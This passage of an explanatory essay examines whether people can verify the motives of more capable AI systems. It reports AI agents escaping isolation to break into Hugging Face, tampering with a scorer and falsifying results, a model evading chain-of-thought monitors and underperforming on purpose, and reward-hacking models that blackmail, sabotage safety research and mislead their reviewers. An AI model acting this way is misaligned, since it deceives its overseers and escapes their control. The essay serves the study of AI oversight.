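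Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group and 22.2% with the hardest. The models in the hardest group had learned their behaviour from examples and had received the more effective kind of training against confessing. With this group, the auditor did worse using nine of the twelve extra tools than using conversation alone.

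Sheshadri and colleagues found a version of the asymmetry of verification: it was easy to check whether the evidence supported a particular guess about a model, but hard to come up with the right guess. For example, one hidden behaviour was to become drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The auditor could read summaries that described exactly this, but it mistook the behaviour for flattery. Overseers are therefore in a much better position if they already suspect a particular motive than if they don't know what to look for. An AI far more capable than its makers might have motives that nobody has thought of.

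If audits often miss hidden motives, a clean result is weak evidence that an AI has none. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an AI has a hidden bad motive, and their audit finds such motives 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still about 8%. If the audit found them 58% of the time, the chance would be about 4.5%.

Real audits could be harder than these exercises. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a behaviour planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than a motive that develops more gradually. The auditor was also a newer model than its targets and probably more capable, so the capability gap favoured the overseer.

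### Looking inside the network

A schemer may have less control over the activity inside its network than over its actions. When a language model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Heidari and colleagues used these numbers to look for evaluation awareness in six models.

They started with 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the second prompt's numbers from the first's, and averaged the differences over all the pairs:

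v = average of (a_user − a_evaluator)

To score a new prompt, they multiplied each of its numbers by the matching number in v and added up the results. A high score means that the model's activity resembles its activity with a real user. Suppose that there were only two numbers and v was (3, −1). A prompt that produced (4, 2) would score 3 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 10, and one that produced (1, 5) would score −2. The second looks more like a test. (The researchers also rescaled v, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

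In a study by Li and colleagues, every model's internal activity distinguished real conversations from test questions better than chance, scoring above 0.7 on their measure at the model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model had noticed a test. Scores based on this internal activity were also almost useless for predicting which answers would contain such a sign.

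One explanation is that models often register a test without mentioning it. Another is that the scores partly reflect other differences between casual chat and test questions, such as style. An experiment by Heidari and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. When they pushed models' activity towards the evaluator side of v, the models talked more about being tested. The effect was large in some models and small in others.

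Detecting that a model has noticed a test is much easier than finding out what it wants. Heidari and colleagues could write their pairs of prompts because they knew the difference between a user and an evaluator. To do the same for motives, researchers would need examples of a very capable AI known to care about people and one known to be only pretending. Models with planted motives are the nearest substitute, but real motives may look different inside a network.

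Researchers can also easily misinterpret a pattern of activity inside a model that they have linked to deception. The model may be deceiving someone, but it may also be reading a detective story or checking an email for fraud. To learn about its motives, researchers would have to show how the pattern affects its choices across many situations.

Internal evidence can still help an auditor by suggesting what to ask. Some of Sheshadri and colleagues' models were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed particular laws. In one group of these models, the auditor discovered this in one of 16 attempts using conversation alone. It succeeded in eight when it also had a tool that breaks a model's activity down into recurring patterns that people can label. Some of the labels concerned AI governance, so the auditor asked about that. But two tools that didn't look inside the model succeeded in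 15 attempts.

If the capability gap grows, an AI may start to use concepts that people don't have. Researchers might then find a pattern that clearly affected the AI's choices but be unable to say what the pattern meant.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, can help researchers work out why an AI did something.

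In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents were trying to do. Cotra, who wrote the story about the eight-year-old, works with Wijk at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their chains of thought.

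According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. The investigators found a different main motive in the agents' reasoning. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents most often wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it, though some did want the solutions to particular tasks.

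The agents had wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. More than 7% of the records contained falsified results, but the investigators found that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

An agent that falsifies a record to fool a scoring program could leave the same record as one that falsifies it to fool its overseers. The agents' written reasoning helped the investigators tell these motives apart. Anyone who saw only the records could easily have assumed the worse motive.

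The inquiry can reveal little about the agents' final goals, though. Learning how the scorer works is a means to passing the test, which may itself be a means to something else. Before the inquiry, METR had called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how those motives arose from training and deployment. The terms the investigators agreed with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, so how training produced their motives remains an open question.

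The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Because they were exchanging messages, some may have picked up their reasons from others, so 700 agents aren't 700 independent sources of evidence. At least one agent refused to take part. Comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum copy of the report, quote that agent as calling the activity malicious.

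The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. METR (2026) says the company supplied fuller records in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out that the earlier data was incomplete. Nearly all the records came from a single week, although OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. One forum commenter objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The investigators, however, said OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by sharing the agents' raw reasoning.

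### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

An inquiry like this one would be much harder if the agents' reasoning didn't reveal what they were trying to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that this is starting to happen.

By most of OpenAI's measures, Astra behaves better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for serious misbehaviour. But Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating and has more control over the contents of its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra managed to deliberately underperform in tests without detection. It also sometimes evaded the company's monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.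 It also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text.

Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or worse detection. Suppose Sol seriously misbehaved in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitors caught 80% of these cases, raising eight flags. Four flags per 1,000 tasks for Astra would mean five cases of misbehaviour if the monitors still caught 80%, but ten, the same as Sol, if they caught only 40%. At least some of the improvement is probably real, because OpenAI's monitoring covers actions as well as reasoning and Astra also did better on other alignment tests, but we can't tell how much from the flags alone.

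Astra's design may be one reason for the change. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says part of the model's reasoning isn't in natural language. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, complained that the original news report had caused undue alarm, and said the company had placed limits on the new design. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes a more pessimistic prediction, that within a year monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job people now use it for. OpenAI says it wants to keep chains of thought useful for monitoring, but accepts that researchers also need other ways to audit alignment.

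Developers can accidentally spoil this evidence. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic unintentionally trained models against their own chains of thought at least twice. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to stop writing it down but still have the intention.

### Predicting motives from how an AI was made

People may be able to learn something about an AI's motives without examining the finished system. Bostrom suggests three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives.

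One way to predict an AI's motives is to rely on its designers' competence. If they can reliably give an AI a particular goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, even before anyone builds it. But today's developers can't write a goal directly into a model, so people would need evidence that training had worked as intended.

The second kind of evidence is inheritance, meaning what is known about the source of an AI's motives. If engineers copied the brain of the nurse, and her colleagues had known her for twenty years, their knowledge of her would be better evidence about the copy than any honeypot test could supply, as long as her motives had survived the process. Language models inherit a great deal from human writing, but some of that writing comes from con men, so the inheritance doesn't by itself show that a model's motives are good.

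The third kind of evidence is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with different goals have reasons to seek some of the same things. Unlike most evidence about motives, predictions based on it become more reliable as AI systems get better at recognising what would serve their goals. But these predictions cover only what well-meaning and scheming AIs have in common. Both have reasons to want resources, so predicting that an AI will seek them doesn't help us tell which kind it is.

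In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes judging an AI's output from judging the process that produced it, much as someone choosing a restaurant can taste the food or inspect the kitchen. Most real evaluations combine the two. Carlsmith doubts that methods such as debate could let ordinary online workers judge new research in string theory. But overseers who can't judge an AI's output might still use its behavior on tasks they can check to predict its behavior on tasks they can't.

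If an AI has answered honestly in 50 subjects where people can check its answers, it seems reasonable to expect honest answers in a 51st where they can't. Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour this way could be extremely powerful if the AI isn't scheming, even without much understanding of its internals. But a schemer has a reason to be honest where people can check and to lie where they can't. It might also hide its abilities by withholding its best work. Carlsmith therefore argues that people need a higher standard of evidence when an AI might be scheming.

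He also considers whether people could get safe, expert-level research from an AI even if it was scheming. He finds this option "quite scary" and says it would probably require strong methods for judging the research itself. Overseers would then again have to check work they may not understand.

### How laypeople choose which experts to trust

People already rely on experts whose work they can't judge. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice can compare their arguments, find out whether other experts agree with them, check their qualifications and track records, and look for biases. For example, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the day he predicted.

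A track record is good evidence of an AI's competence, but weaker evidence of its motives. Each eclipse tests an astronomer's predictive method, whereas a scheming AI can behave perfectly until it would gain from betrayal. Biases are also harder to look for in an AI than in a human expert. A patient can find out whether a drug company is paying her doctor, but an AI's overseers are still trying to discover what its interests are.

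Goldman also warns that a second expert who merely repeats what the first one believes adds no evidence. The same may be true when AI systems with similar training vouch for one another.

### Each generation vouching for the next

People could also apply nested oversight, the chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied, to motives, with each AI vouching for a slightly more capable one. If each of ten judgements has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

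0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or about 60%.

For a 95% chance overall, each judgement would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

The errors may not be independent. If the only risk were a single flaw that would ruin either every step or none, the whole chain could be as reliable as one step. But an AI with bad motives that passed inspection might also deliberately approve successors with bad motives. And people would have to know that the 95% figure was accurate for systems far more capable than any they had checked themselves.

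In a comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Yudkowsky asks how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could come to trust an AI to tell them which are good. He imagines Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, trying to train an AI in 2020 to say honestly whether the foundation's forecast of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. In his example, the foundation can train the AI only on material the foundation has produced. If that material contains the mistaken forecast, it is hard to see how the AI would learn to point out the mistake.

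One reply in the discussion is that developers can train an AI on problems whose answers they can check, even if they couldn't have solved the problems themselves. This training might well produce an AI that is better than its makers at finding right answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will report its answers honestly when nobody can check them.

### Could people delegate without verifying?

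An argument from 2026 holds that verification is the wrong aim, and that people should instead ask when they can safely delegate. Scientists rely on many results they have never reproduced. They can do this because others can examine the methods and challenge the conclusions, and because researchers answer for their work. In the same way, people might trust an AI to evaluate other AI systems without full evidence of its motives, if it met three conditions:

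1. It can apply general principles sensibly to cases that the principles don't settle.
2. It handles unusual cases in a stable and predictable way.
3. It accepts correction, and people are actually able to correct it.

The argument is right that people don't need proof before they rely on someone. But the second and third conditions concern what the AI would do in situations nobody has seen, so overseers would need evidence for them too. A scheming AI could handle every test case predictably and accept every correction until it was powerful enough to refuse. Evaluation awareness especially threatens the third condition, because it can hide the errors people would need to correct.

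The argument for delegation works better when people limit what the AI can do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI is working against a hospital. Letting it draw up the staff rota would save £10,000 if it is honest and cost £50,000 if it isn't. The expected gain is

0.95 × £10,000 − 0.05 × £50,000 = £7,000.

Letting an AI run every hospital in the region might save £10 million if it is honest and cost £1 billion if it isn't. With a 5% chance that it is dishonest, the expected loss is £40.5 million. Evidence about its motives that is good enough to trust it with the rota is therefore far too weak to trust it with the region's hospitals. People would need to be almost certain of both an AI's motives and its judgement to let it make every kind of decision.

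People can get useful work from an AI even if they have only weak evidence about its motives, as long as the limits on its actions hold. A more capable AI is more likely to find a way around those limits. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face isolated from one another, and had never assigned them the attack.

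## Does what people cannot check shape the motives an AI acquires?

Someone who audits a finished AI is looking for motives it already has. But people also judge an AI's work during training, and training adjusts the AI towards whatever they approve of. If they approve of the wrong things because they can't check the work well, those limits can help cause bad motives as well as hide them. The verification claim would then lend the motive claim some support without implying it.

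### Scoring 95 and scoring 100

Suppose a doctor trains an AI by marking its answers to 100 medical questions. She marks 95 correctly. On the other five, she believes something that newer research has overturned, so she marks the right answer wrong and the outdated answer right. The table compares two systems, each capable enough to achieve exactly what it aims at.

| What the system aims at | Right answers | Answers the doctor approves |
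|---|---|---|
| Giving the right answer | 100 | 95 |
| Winning the doctor's approval | 95 | 100 |

Training uses only the doctor's marks, so it favours the system that aims at her approval, although that system gives patients worse advice.

This happens only if the AI can predict her mistakes. If she made five random mistakes, no AI could predict them, and both would score about 95. An AI that could predict her only poorly might even lose marks by trying to please her. If it identified three of her five outdated beliefs but wrongly attributed four others to her, it would score 94. Aiming at approval raises an AI's score more as the AI gets better at predicting its judge and as the judge makes more predictable mistakes. A wider capability gap is likely to increase both.

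Großmann connects this problem with Goodhart's law, the idea that optimizing hard for a measure can make it stop tracking what it was supposed to measure. He cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which training a model to score well on an imperfect measure first improved its real performance and then, as training continued, made it worse.

An AI could score 100 with any of several motives, though. According to Redwood Research's "behavioral selection model", training tends to produce whatever motives lead to the behaviour it selects. The AI might want the doctor's approval, or it might want power later and please her until then. Some researchers reply that an AI needn't end up wanting reward, because reward shapes habits that apply in particular situations. For example, the AI might learn to follow older textbooks. It would then give the same five wrong answers but have no reason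 to deceive the doctor about anything else.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes the same problem in a system that only has to answer questions. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some of these actions stop thieves, but others might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

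To forecast what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. People want to get at that information, so they train another part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. This could produce either of two very different reporters:

- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the diamond has gone, it answers that the diamond has gone.
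- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer. If a theft leaves no trace on camera, it answers that the diamond is safe.

If people mark any training case wrongly, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores higher than the other reporter, just as the approval-seeking system does with the doctor's mistakes. If people mark every case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and score equally well, so even perfect marking isn't enough to separate them. Likewise, if the doctor left her five bad questions unmarked, both systems in the table would score 95 out of 95.

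Something other than the score has to favour honesty, and Christiano and colleagues examine several candidates. Developers could reward faster reporters, for example, since imitating a person's whole train of thought takes work. But translating the predictor's model of the vault could take even more work if that model is enormous. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because scenes that look identical to a person can come from very different situations. But a human simulator could also vary its answers, by choosing at random among the situations that a person would think possible.

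Developers could also look for a statistical pattern in the answers. Suppose that whenever the AI uses a certain trick with the vault's computer memory, there is a 49% chance that it tampers with the camera and a 1% chance that it really protects the diamond. A person who doesn't understand the trick sees a safe diamond on camera about half the time, and thinks tampering and real protection are equally good explanations. The human simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of each. It also reports that they almost never happen together, because either one is enough to explain the picture. The direct translator's answers wouldn't show this pattern, so developers could penalise any reporter whose answers did. But a more elaborate human simulator might learn to disguise the pattern.

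Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mistakes in marking. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident it is wrong. They could train an AI critic to point out reasons for doubt, which might lead the doctor to leave her five bad questions unmarked. They could also recheck any example with an unusually large influence on the result. The more examples the training needs, the lower the error rate must be. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. With a billion examples, people might need an error rate of about one in a billion.

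These worst-case arguments show that a training method could fail, but not how often it would. The questions are also about plain facts, such as where the diamond is, and were deliberately chosen to avoid what the AI is trying to do. People would find it much harder to grade answers about an AI's motives, because they can rarely be sure of the right answer even in simple cases.

### An experiment with human judges

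The best-known evidence that training can make models better at fooling people is now in doubt. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In this common method, developers build a system that predicts people's ratings, then train a model to score well on it. One model in the study chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

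| Task, and what the training rewarded | How often judges were wrong, before and after training | How often they accepted wrong work, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitating judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, imitating users' votes on chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

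After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more accurate. The model trained to answer questions made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The model trained to write code produced programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct work directly, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

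In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the experiments. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and that this may explain much of the result. They fixed and reran one experiment and found no support for the original claims. In a forum post about the critique, they admit that their evidence is "not comprehensive", since it covers only one of the three setups.

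Given the critique, the figures in the table are a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does, but the incentive in the doctor example remains. The same incentive led Kenton and colleagues' maths model to learn to impersonate its judge. That judge was an AI, though, so it remains uncertain how easily ordinary training teaches models to fool people.

### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that exploits a bad test can learn much more than how to cheat on that test. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. The Anthropic researchers trained models on programming tasks with loopholes and gave them hints about how to cheat. The models learned to cheat, and then, in unrelated situations, they pretended to share their developers' goals, sabotaged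 safety research and reasoned about harmful aims of their own.

Jose and Stastny repeated the main experiment with a Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating over honest work. The model could stop the program before the tests ran, for example, or write the expected answers straight into the code. They then looked for wider misbehaviour by having an AI auditor hold long conversations with the model and by placing the model in two simulated offices. In one, it could use blackmail to prevent the installation of a system for detecting misaligned AI. In the other, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would give it a larger role in the company.

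Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but its misalignment scores were about as low as those of models that hadn't learned to cheat. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

The tests rewarded cheating whether or not the instructions allowed it, so the reward alone can't explain how the models turned out. A likely explanation is that language models learn from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat against its instructions may come to behave like such a person. Cheating that the instructions allow may not have this effect, just as someone who bluffs at poker, where the rules allow it, has no reason to start lying to friends.

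Jose and Stastny tested this explanation by training some models on invented documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views. When those models learned to cheat, they also took on the views. Breaking the existing link between cheating and bad character was much harder. They wrote about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. A model trained on these documents described reward hacking favourably and defended this opinion when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

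That failure is also a reason for caution about verification, because the model passed every test of whether it had accepted the new belief, but those tests did not indicate how it would respond to further training.

Inoculation prompting may not be reliable either. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models tested. They also cite earlier work showing that complicated traits need specific prompts. A developer who knows a test is bad can easily tell a model that cheating on it is allowed. But the doctor can't tell her AI that it may repeat her outdated beliefs, because she doesn't know they are outdated.

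These experiments show that a flaw in checking can produce bad behaviour in very different situations, but the capability gap didn't cause the flaw. The researchers wrote the bad tests on purpose, and their model wasn't exceptionally capable. A more capable AI would find more loopholes without hints, and people would notice fewer of them.

### Learning more than the teacher knows

Flawed marking doesn't always produce a flawed student. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. They found that the student could outperform its teacher, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. The experiment stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It has three steps, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out:

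1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the *weak* performance.
2. Train a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the *weak-to-strong* performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

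Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%. The student recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that copied its teacher would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse than its teacher would have a negative PGR. Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level student could recover a substantial part of the gap with only a GPT-2-level teacher, even though GPT-2 was four years older.

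This is surprising, because the training rewards the student for agreeing with its teacher. One explanation is that a large model has already learned much about the task, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. It may then learn the general rule before it learns the exceptions that the teacher's mistakes introduce. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that some theories depend on stopping training early, before the student has fully absorbed those mistakes.

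A student can fail to outperform its teacher if it trains on too few of the teacher's examples or too many. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 examples memorised them all and did no better than the teacher on new cases, but with 2,000 examples it overtook the teacher. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) proves that a student free to fit an unlimited supply of its teacher's answers ends up no better than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites large studies of language models in which adding more of the teacher's examples eventually eliminated the gain.

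That result fits the doctor example. Her outdated beliefs may look like random slips to an AI that sees a few hundred of her marks, but over a million marks they form a pattern it can learn.

Students also do badly when the teacher has to judge unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image recognition with 19 kinds of corrupted picture, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of them. This is worrying because an overseer of a much more capable AI would constantly be judging unfamiliar work. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) presents a theoretical analysis. In the setting it studies, the student's prior beliefs and the teacher's answers are both biased, and the standard methods of combining them don't reliably lead to the truth.

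Newer methods try to pick out the teacher's good answers. In *Trust Functions* (2026), the student learns when to trust its teacher, and the paper describes the result as nearly lossless. The method draws on evidence that a model's internal activity can indicate whether an answer is correct even when the model's stated answer is wrong. If that holds for much more capable systems, the doctor's AI might learn to discount her marks on the questions where her knowledge is out of date.

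Nearly all of this work measures accuracy, and an accurate student could have any motive. The teachers are small models that make honest mistakes on questions with known answers. Without those answers, nobody could calculate the strong ceiling or the PGR. If a student did work no human could judge, people would have to assume that its departures from its teacher were improvements.

### Motives from human writing

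A student can go beyond its teacher only if it brings something of its own, and a language model brings largely what it learned from human writing. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith argued that this gives AI developers an advantage that evolution lacked. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but the animals had no concept of this, so they couldn't want it and came to want food and sex instead. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and kindness before anyone starts to reward it. Training may therefore only need to strengthen a motive that the model can already represent.

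Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. He also showed his audience strange phrases, such as "they parted illusions", that a model kept repeating in its private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. He finds it plausible that today's methods will produce somewhat alien motives. But he complains that some pessimists treat every strange transcript as evidence for their view and ignore how easily developers have produced fairly reasonable assistants.

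He also questions whether an AI with slightly wrong motives must be disastrous. An image classifier may label a subtly altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus, a mistake no person would make, and still label most pictures correctly. Similarly, an AI could behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations without seizing power when it has the chance. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that the AI will behave oddly when it has that chance, and that it will do so by seizing power.

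This reasoning assumes that developers can get good behaviour in training. Carlsmith says this is harder once an AI is too sophisticated for people to evaluate what it does. The reward-hacking experiments also suggest that a bad reward can lead a model to act like the cheats and villains in the human writing it learned from. The doctor's AI may have an accurate concept of honesty, but her marks still push it slightly away from honesty on five questions in every hundred.

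### Ten failures that people can measure

Developers can work to reduce a bad tendency if they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents. They chose ten failures that researchers already had tests for, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and saw the scores. The agents could not use any test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

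The agents' score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method had covered, so it has the same form as PGR. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests by multiplying them and taking a root. A method that covered 64% of the distance on one test and none on another would average 32%, but under this rule it scores zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing the behaviour on one test and ignoring it on the rest.

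For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Improving the score on a single test worked much less well because the gains didn't generalise. This suggests that several different checks can teach a model something broader than how to pass each one.

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed methods. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favors the agents, because each agent team tried about 150 methods and reported the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

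In a trial that comes closer to the problem of a capability gap, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on an index of general ability (158, against 156). After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A slightly weaker AI can improve a stronger one's measured behaviour, but this two-point gap is far smaller than the one that worries Hinton.

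The agents faced a version of the doctor problem because they, too, were working for a score. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier result, but eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

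Chen and colleagues' results are encouraging for failures that people already know how to measure. When a failure is new, or so rare that nobody has built a test for it, agents have no test results to improve. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A model that has stopped flattering people may have learned only that graders no longer reward flattery.

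### Does the gap limit only verification?

The capability gap can affect an AI's motives as well as people's ability to check them, so "only" is too strong. It can do this when people train an AI by rewarding work they can't judge well. It needn't have the same effect on an AI that learns mostly from tasks with reliable checks, or one whose developers don't grade work they're unsure about. Even where the gap makes bad motives more likely, the experiments with inoculation prompting and weak teachers suggest that the AI may not acquire them. The conclusion that the gap can make bad motives more likely is also much weaker than the motive claim.

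The two problems make each other worse, though, because flawed checks will miss the motives they produce. If the doctor who trained the AI also inspects it before release, the approval-seeking system will score 100 again, and an honest system would look slightly worse.

A second doctor who shares only one of the first doctor's outdated beliefs could catch four of the AI's five errors. If developers keep her out of the training, she remains a fairly independent check on the finished system. If they use her to correct the first doctor's marks, the AI may learn to answer those four questions correctly, but neither doctor will be able to detect the remaining error.
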